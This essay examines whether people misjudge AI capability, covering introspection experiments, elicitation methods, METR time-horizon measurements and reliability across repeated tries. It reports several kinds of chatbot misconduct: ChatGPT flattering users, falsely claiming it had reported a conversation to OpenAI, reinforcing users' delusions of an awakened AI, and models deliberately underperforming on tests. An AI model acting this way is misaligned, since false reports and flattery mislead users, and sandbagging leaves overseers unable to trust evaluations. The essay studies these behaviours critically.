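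The models on the site improved a lot over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes for "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone judging progress by user satisfaction would have seen no improvement.

Even so, voters who judge models more harshly may not be underestimating them. According to the researchers, a voter rejects both answers when neither meets her minimum standard. That can happen because her standard has risen, or because she reads more carefully and notices an invented fact she would have missed a year earlier. In the second case, she used to overestimate the model and now judges it more accurately. The votes also came from the general public in 2023 and 2024, and nobody asked the voters what they expected of future models. The later steps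 of the engineer's argument, from frustration to low forecasts, remain anecdotal.

A related complaint is that people stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. The Stanford psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro noticed people doing this after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested it. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 traits were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that AI seemed to lack, such as personality and morality, but they didn't give lower ratings to logic, language or the other traits that AI shared. So people may shift their attention to what machines can't do, but this experiment found no sign that they devalue the abilities machines have. The ratings also measured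 people's views of human nature, and someone can think love is more important than logic without misjudging how well a model reasons.

Some programmers suggest that other people were never impressed enough by language models. People who have studied computing know how badly computers used to handle ordinary language, but to those who haven't, a chatbot may seem only slightly better than a search engine. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal.

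People can also underestimate a model by comparing it with an idealised human. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examines an earlier study in which people understood tricky sentences better than language models did. When participants couldn't reread the sentence after seeing the question, their accuracy fell below that of GPT-4 and another model. This may not be a fairer comparison, since a language model has the whole text available while it answers. But people also made some of the mistakes that had seemed specific to language models, for example with sentences about two people doing something to each other.

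## What a model's own statements about its abilities are worth

A user who doesn't trust her own judgment of a chatbot can ask the chatbot how advanced it is. The answer may be that both it and AI in general are more advanced than most people realise. A language model could easily produce that answer for ordinary reasons, whether or not it is true, even though the model may seem well placed to know.

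### Where the sentence comes from

Language models learn from human writing that includes decades of science fiction about machines with hidden powers and many recent essays arguing that the public underestimates AI. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) points out that this writing also includes many people's reflections on their own thoughts, so a model can convincingly act introspective without being so.

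Models also tend to rate AI too highly as a subject. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 of them, and about three-quarters of their general top-five recommendation lists included AI, nearly always in first place. The requests all asked for the best or most promising options, which may encourage models to mention AI. The results on pay are harder to explain that way. When the researchers changed a job's title from an ordinary one to an AI one but kept its other details the same, the models' salary estimates rose by 10%, about 7% more than the real difference in pay justified.

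Most chatbots then go through further training in which people, or other models, rate their answers. People often like answers that agree with them, so this training can reward agreement as well as accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A chatbot trained this way may say yes to a user who asks "You're more advanced than they let you admit, aren't you?" because the question shows which answer she would like.

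Long conversations add to the effect. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Axios that a user is talking to "a character that the model is playing". With each new message, the model receives the earlier conversation again and continues it. If a chatbot has spent two weeks playing a machine that is slowly waking up, the most natural continuation is for the machine to wake up a little more.

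Training can also make a model's statements too modest, so a modest answer is no more trustworthy than a boastful one. Companies have trained many chatbots to deny having thoughts or feelings. A model's training text also ends some months before its release, so most of what that text says about language models describes older, weaker ones. If a model's answer relies on those descriptions, its estimate of current AI will be too low.

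### The awakened chatbots of 2025

In 2025, journalists reported on people who became convinced that their chatbots were conscious. A woman in Idaho told *Rolling Stone* that her husband, a mechanic, began using ChatGPT for help at work and came to believe that his questions had brought it to life. The chatbot called itself Lumina and gave him the title "spark bearer". *The New York Times* reported that a Florida man with a history of serious mental illness believed OpenAI had killed a being called Juliet who lived inside ChatGPT. Police shot and killed him when he charged at them with a knife.

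Chatbots did make such claims in saved conversations, but nobody has shown that any of these chatbots had abilities that other copies of the same model lacked. Earlier experiments on conversation showed that people readily see a mind in text. The accounts came mostly from users and their families, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, or how often a chatbot causes a delusion rather than reinforcing an existing one. OpenAI estimated that October that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be over half a million people, but that figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

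Some of a chatbot's claims about its abilities are easier to check than a claim to be conscious, and at least one has proved false. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT persuaded a Canadian recruiter that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised that he hadn't, ChatGPT told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript and asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT had no way to report it.

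### Predicting their own answers

These cases show that a model's statements about itself can be false, but such statements could still carry some information. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would prefer a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same kind of examples. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information the second model didn't have. But this worked only on simple tasks and after special training.

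Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model might be simulating itself by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. If so, the method would help little with questions about ability. A model can work out which of two options it would choose, but it can't simulate a week of programming to find out whether it would succeed.

Other tests have found less self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. In another test, researchers planted hints in questions. Models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

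### Detecting a planted thought

Researchers can test whether a model's statement depends on what is happening inside the model by changing something inside it and seeing whether the statement changes. Lindsey (2026) did this with several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked the model about a word such as "bread", recorded its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

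With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same patterns also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions. But it failed most of the time, sometimes oddly. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

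The value of such an answer depends on how much more often the model gives it when it is true than when it is false:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{false})}$$

If *R* is 1, the answer carries no information. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, so *R* for a "yes" is at least 0.20/0.03, or about 7. If half of all trials had an injection, a "yes" would raise the probability of one from 50% to at least 87%, but a "no" would lower it only to about 44%, so a model's denial that anything has changed is very weak evidence.

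Later experiments have partly confirmed this result in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected injections in a moderate share of trials, with no false alarms under several prompt wordings. Before its assistant training, the model had reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing the part of the assistant model's activations responsible for refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The unmodified model's denials had therefore understated what it could detect.

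In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine concepts into a model, removed the injection, and then asked the model which concept it had been. Picking the right one every time would take 3.17 bits of information. The model's answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits, depending on the prompt and setting, so they gave some information about the concept but were often wrong.

It is less clear that models are observing their own workings. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed nothing inside the model but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injected thoughts, and couldn't tell the prompt from an injection even when the researchers offered both as possible answers. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual. Smaller models may not notice even that. *Introspection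 Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes to any question, including factual ones where the correct answer was no.

The clearest negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight downloadable models with over 78,000 measurements. The models' answers pointed more strongly to a change in an altered run than in an unaltered one 50.07% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But a simple statistical classifier that read the activations of two of the models could tell whether a run had been altered 75% of the time for one and 96% for the other, and a model trained to report such changes was almost always right. So the activations contained information about the change that the models' answers didn't reflect. The eight models had at most 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training),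 so larger ones might do better. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected "pain" state, which changed the model's behaviour but raised reports of pain by at most 2.2 percentage points over comparable control tests.

None of these experiments tested whether models can assess their own abilities. A model that can detect a planted thought about bread may not be able to tell whether it can do a company's accounts.

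### Confidence and performance

Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to estimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and identifying hand-drawn sketches, and afterwards asked how well they thought they had done. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups tended to overestimate themselves beforehand. After the tasks, people typically lowered their estimates, but the chatbots didn't and, if anything, became more overconfident.

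Google's Gemini did worst on the sketches. It predicted it would identify 10.03 out of 20, identified 0.93 on average, and afterward estimated that it had identified 14.40, about fifteen times its actual score. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, so Gemini's result wasn't typical of chatbots. Anthropic's Sonnet was less overconfident than the others. Over two years of data collection, the researchers found overconfidence in successive versions, but those versions are now old.

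Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that a model may have better information about its accuracy than it puts into words. Ferrara found something similar in one model, which always gave the same answer about whether something had changed but was less confident when something had changed.

### Hopeful about AI, late on the dates

A chatbot's claim that AI *in general* is further along than people think is like any other observer's claim, rather than a report on itself. Researchers can compare a chatbot's opinions with people's and its forecasts with events. Two such comparisons seem to contradict each other.

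*Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compares how seven language models and 337 people answered a 39-question survey about artificial general intelligence. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) presents the result as a possible influence on public opinion. But the researchers tested the models around New Year 2024, and most of the people were in Serbia, many of them students or staff at two university networks.

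The scores don't really show that commercial models are more favourable than open ones, as they might be if companies trained them to promote their own goals. GPT-4 scored highest at 4.12, but the small open model Mistral 7B scored 4.11, and Google's Bard, a commercial model, scored lowest at 3.32. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, an account of the research by one of its authors, mentions a student noticing that commercial models seemed more favourable, but says that the study didn't show deliberate manipulation.

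In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. The advances came after each model's training data ended, and all six tended to predict dates that were too late.

| Model | End of training data | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months late |
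| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months late |

Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the questions, which covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. If ten advances will arrive over the next ten years, one each year in an unknown order, a sensible forecaster would guess about five years for each. After two years, two will have arrived, taking one year on average, so her forecasts for those two will look four years too late on average even though she made no mistake.

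That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 faced nearly the same period and their errors differed by 22 months. People also dated 100 AI-related advances more accurately than GPT-4o when both had the same background information. The researchers scored each date as e^(−0.1*m*) for an error of *m* months. People averaged 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.54, which correspond to constant errors of about four and six months. But the people answered after many of the advances had happened, and may have half-remembered some despite being told to skip any they recognised.

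Wu and colleagues also asked models to forecast progress in AI. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%. Every model predicted that it would reach 83% after May, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% that month.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The survey covered excitement, trust, safety and expected benefits, but not when AI would reach human level. A chatbot could therefore be enthusiastic about AI's future and still expect the next advance later than it actually comes. The two studies also used mostly different models, and much of the second was about biology, medicine and other sciences. Neither study asked the models how capable AI already was.

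### What a self-report must track

One of Lindsey's requirements for introspection is that a model's description of an internal state would change if that state were different. By the same standard, a model's statement about its ability should change when the ability changes, but not when only the wording of the question does.

A model's report about itself can look accurate without relying on any access to its own internal state. In one experiment, a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature. It seems to be guessing from the kind of sentence it was asked for, as any reader could.

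The wording of the question also affected the results in Lindsey's experiment. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, it answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. *R* therefore fell from at least 7 to about 2, although the model and the injections were the same. Only two of the 50 answers after an injection gave any sign that the model had detected the concept.

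A user can try a rough version of this test by asking a chatbot in several new conversations whether it is more capable than people think, and in several others whether it is less capable. If it agrees with both, its agreement isn't evidence for either claim. She can also put the first question to a much weaker model, and if that model makes the same claim, the claim doesn't depend on ability. A more informative test would be to choose 20 tasks whose results she can check, ask the chatbot which ones it will fail, and then give it the tasks and count how many of its predictions were right.

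## How much ability ordinary use fails to bring out

A chatbot that fails some of those 20 tasks may still be able to do them. Perhaps the user asked for an immediate answer to a problem that takes several steps, or gave the model no way to run the program it had written. For this reason, professional testers put a lot of work into elicitation, and the same model can score very differently depending on how much they do. Someone who has only typed plain questions may know exactly how well a model answers them and still underestimate what it can do.

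### Five ways to use the same model

Suppose a shopkeeper pastes 40 invoices into a simple chatbot and asks for only the total. A language model writes a few characters at a time and can do only limited calculation for each piece. It has to write the first digits of the total before it has written down any additions, so it will probably get the total wrong.

She might do better by asking for a running total. Each subtotal becomes part of the text the model reads before writing the next one, which spreads the work over 40 easy additions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites mathematical results showing that the usual kind of language model can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once.

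If the model has a tool for running code, it only needs to copy the amounts into a short program. The shopkeeper can also have it try several times and discard any attempt that fails a check. For example, if every invoice adds 20% tax, the total tax must be a fifth of the total before tax. A software company could also train the model further on thousands of invoices with known totals, which changes the model itself.

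Repeated attempts help most when there is a reliable check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But without a way to check the answers, the user has about 95 wrong answers and five right ones, and can't tell which are right. Real attempts are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model may fail the same task every time, as GPT-5 did with many of METR's tasks.

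Bengio and colleagues noted in October 2025 that companies trained all the major general-purpose models to reason, so someone who types a plain question today automatically gets reasoning that users in 2022 had to ask for. Testers still do more than ordinary users to bring out a model's ability. Before scoring a model, METR's staff try it on a small separate set of tasks and fix failures that don't reflect its ability. They also choose a suitable scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working.

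### Why a failure proves less than a success

An agent that writes a working compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) has shown that it can do so, at least with that set-up. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, misread the instructions or needed another tool.

A pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. In a made-up example, a model with some ability passes a poor test 30% of the time, and a model without it passes 1% of the time. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a pass should raise that to 97%, but a failure should lower it only to 41%. With a better test, which a model with the ability passes 95% of the time, a failure would lower it to 5%, so better elicitation mainly makes failures more informative.

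For the same reason, test scores tend to understate a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may underestimate the ceiling of AI ability. It often can't train the models further, doesn't give them as much computing power as possible while they answer, and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. A model may also underperform deliberately, although the institute had seen this only when testers asked for it.

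Successes can also mislead, because a model may have seen the answers. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by almost five hours, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was 5–10%. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere.

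Luck matters when testers count the best of many tries. If a question counts as solved when at least one of ten attempts is right, a random guesser will solve 94% of four-option multiple-choice questions. Open-ended tasks have a similar problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise.

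People also choose which successes to show. A demonstration video usually shows the attempt that worked, and viewers seldom learn how many failed. Training can have a similar effect, even when companies don't intend it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks involved cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies were already training their models to do. The range that mattered most had only 14 tasks at the time, so one or two extra successes could significantly lengthen a model's time horizon.

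A test's set-up can contain part of the answer. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. In an easy version, the testers give the model the database keys for the DNA sequences it needs. In a harder version, the model has to work out which sequences to look for. Someone who saw only a success on the easy version could think the model had chosen the sequences as a biologist would, when the testers had chosen them.

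### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A student's exam performance can exceed their competence if they cheat, or fall short of it if they panic. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the same distinction, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts.

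Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, which doesn't require the system to "know" anything. They argue that researchers question whether both successes and failures reflect competence when they study people, but almost always question only successes when they study language models. If a model does badly, researchers rarely ask whether something got in its way.

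The simplest example is about grammar. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or they can measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Measuring probability often gives better results. A model can therefore be sensitive to a rule of grammar and still do badly when someone asks it about the rule, as many fluent speakers would.

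Unequal conditions can also make people look better than models. In a 2022 study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

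It can be hard to say whether a model lacks an ability or whether something else keeps it from showing that ability. Language models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but their scores drop when the alphabet is scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Both readings are possible, since coping with an unfamiliar alphabet could be considered part of reasoning by analogy. The dispute matters less to an observer who only wants to know what work AI can do, because if adding the tool solves the problem, the model and tool together can do the work.

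Researchers have also looked inside models for hidden competence. In one experiment, they trained a small network on modular addition, the kind of sum in which 10 o'clock plus five hours is 3 o'clock. The network developed a general method for these sums, but at first it still did badly on new ones because answers it had memorised interfered. Its score improved once further training removed the memorised answers. Finding the method inside the network is better evidence of hidden ability than an explanation offered after a failure, but nobody can yet check a frontier model this thoroughly for an ability such as running a company's accounts.

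Observers may also excuse people's mistakes more readily than a model's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the tendency to treat a human error as a slip and a model's error as proof that it lacks the ability. METR does something similar in its time horizons when it calculates how long a task takes people from the attempts that succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. At a doubling time of four months, that is only about six to ten weeks of progress.

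"Ideal conditions" is the weak part of the definition. If they include unlimited further training, almost any network has almost any ability, and the claim that AI is more capable than it looks becomes trivial. Millière and Rathkopf partly answer this by saying that a table of memorised sums wouldn't amount to competence at addition, because it can't handle new sums. By the same reasoning, if a little training on invoices lets a model do many unfamiliar kinds of bookkeeping, most of that ability was probably there already. If the model can then handle only similar invoices, the training has mostly taught it something new.

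### Gains measured in training compute

In the best-known demonstration of elicitation, from 2022, Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. This raised the score of one of OpenAI's models from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. The model was the same, so anyone who had judged its arithmetic from plain questions had greatly underestimated it.

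To compare such gains across benchmarks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed them in a common unit. If a model trained with an amount of computing *C* improves when someone applies a technique to it, and an unaided model would have needed *C*′ to reach the same score, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

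Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On these tests, learning to use tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
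|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| 100 attempts, with a trained checker choosing one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
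| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These gains imply a rough time lag. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about one year of growth in training compute, and a gain of 20 equals about two. The actual lag would be shorter because algorithms were also improving, but an observer who ignored these techniques could still have been many months behind on the tasks where the techniques worked.

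The individual figures aren't very reliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the scores from the papers that introduced each technique, whose writers had reason to choose tasks on which it worked well. The gain from instruction training, for example, ranges from thousands to nothing depending on the task. Cost also matters, because a user who won't pay 200 times as much for an answer can be right about what she will get from the model while underestimating what it can do.

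Newer evidence suggests the gap has narrowed on some tests. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, the UK AI Security Institute compared the best models in a basic scaffold with the best agents outside developers had built. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Each new generation of models, when run in the basic scaffold, did worse than the previous generation's best agent. By late 2025 the two sets of results were converging. The institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important, scores were nearing the benchmark's ceiling, or developers hadn't yet built scaffolds to suit the latest models.

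Companies have also built some of these techniques into the models. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. But companies used reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which may have added new abilities as well as bringing out existing ones, so the rise doesn't show that a better prompt could have got 25% from the models of January 2025.

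### Large software projects

In early 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that he had badly underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long. That fivefold error equals about nine months of progress at a doubling time of four months, though he thinks progress on these tasks is faster than that.

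Twenty times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's range for these tasks was one month to several years, so a factor of 20 falls near the bottom, and he thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He expected the horizon to be much shorter at 90% success.

When results are easy to check, companies can train models more easily, as Karpathy noted, and an agent can write its own tests and keep working until its program passes them. A bad decision then wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave agents two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result came close to a sizeable commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

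The agents had some human help. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build, which measures to improve and what infrastructure to use. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities, nudge them to continue when they tried to stop, and tell them to clean up their code. That is very little help for months of work, but it came from someone who knows a lot about AI agents. He didn't say what the projects were, so outsiders can't judge how typical they are. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives some independent support, citing agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, each worth weeks or months of human work.

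Greenblatt attributed most of the factor of 20 to differences between the tasks, not to METR failing to get the best out of its models, so the figure is not a good measure of hidden ability. The harder tasks left in METR's suite are more difficult to check or to solve by gradual improvement, and models lack some of the skills they require. On a research task that called for good ideas, his agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. As late as October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI measured in its own work.

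He did find more room to improve elicitation than he had expected, mainly on large jobs. He thinks scaffolds matter most when a task would fill at least a third of a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Ordinary users may therefore get most of a model's ability on a short question but much less on a project that lasts for weeks.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

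Testers can find a model's limit only if they have tasks it fails, and by February 2026 METR was running short of such tasks. In a progress report, METR (2026) called even its expanded suite "nearly saturated".

Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month. METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of those reliably. The confidence interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, with the upper end more than twice the length of the longest task. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

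The true figure isn't necessarily higher than the estimate. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, but most of the changes METR tried making to the analysis would lower the estimate.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 | METR |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 | METR |
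| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Frontier models fall by about 30%, but possibly by 0–60% | METR |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Models rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

Crediting Opus 4.6 with more successes lowers its 50% horizon but almost doubles its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to slope gently to fit those failures, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

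The trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the suite had run out of hard enough tasks only for people who accept a 50% success rate. He is right that it still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80%, since even the Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of only a few hours. But the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves can double the 80% horizon but lower the 50% horizon by at most 35%.

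Testers can write longer tasks, but beyond some point a longer task isn't necessarily harder. Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a project lasting many months is often a collection of jobs that take a few weeks each. An agent that could reliably do two-week jobs and keep good records might make progress on a project of almost any size. One of her colleagues suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

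In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues still warned in the title of their update that capabilities were "getting harder to measure". METR also developed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. It first used this measure on the contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. A contest like this is harder to exhaust because a faster method is nearly always possible, but the result covers a single task and the human cost is very uncertain.

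### Retesting an unchanged model

The cleanest way to measure how much ability testers miss is to keep an exact copy of a model and retest it years later. Researchers would run the old method and the best new one on the same tasks, with the same scoring, and report what each cost. Any reliable improvement with the new method would be ability the original testers missed.

In January 2026, METR measured several older models again with its expanded task suite. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Most of the estimates should have risen if better methods had uncovered hidden ability, but METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, so they are weak evidence about elicitation. When METR moved its original tasks to new software without changing them, o3's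 estimate fell.

Smaller experiments have kept both the model and the problem fixed. Millière and Rathkopf describe one with Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. Huginn had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. With only a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the right answer, "glow sticks". Other researchers found that a reasoning model scored higher on hard mathematics and science questions when they let it write more before answering. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of long tasks until Greenblatt changed his prompts and scaffold, but he gave no scores from before and after.

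Each of these shows that a model can fail at something it is able to do, but none shows how much ability in a typical model went unnoticed when it was new, because the researchers chose problems on which extra computing or a better scaffold was likely to help. Open-weight models would be the best candidates for a proper retest, since anyone can keep a copy indefinitely. Leaked answers would be less of a worry than usual if the testers used tasks written after the model's release and didn't let it search the web, because the model can't have trained on those tasks.

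## Reliability and performance in real work

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it, so observers can underestimate AI. They can also easily overestimate it if they see only one success, because the model may fail the next time. The best evidence that people overestimate AI comes from repeated tests and real jobs, though some of it is already out of date.

### One success and twenty in a row

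Suppose an agent books business trips. Each trip takes 20 steps, from reading the traveller's calendar to filing the receipts, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the trip, the chance that it gets a whole trip right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The agent would get nearly two trips in three wrong, even though someone who watched a single step would probably call it dependable. To get nine trips in ten right, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

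Agents often do better in real jobs because they can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 97.5%, and it gets 60% of trips right. Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a time zone may get five bookings wrong on one trip and none on the next, which leaves more trips with no mistakes than the formula predicts.

If a model succeeds on 70% of independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of four attempts works is 99%, but the chance that all four work is only 24%. A customer who places four orders needs all four to work. If the model instead always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest, both figures are 70%. The gap between the two figures depends on how much the model's results vary on the same task.

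### Easy questions asked four times

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on questions most people find easy. The researchers, who work at Google, started from widely shared social media posts about new models making silly mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants.

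The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants of the questions. The least consistent model got at least one of four answers right in about 99% of question families, but all four right in only 19%.

For the best models, much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being correct, all four will be correct about 89% of the time. The 86% result is close to that, so it doesn't suggest that these models are much more erratic than expected from their single-try scores.

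The exam also doesn't represent ordinary use, because in May and June 2026 the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the mistake looked absurd. A user who asks about recipes will see fewer errors than these scores suggest.

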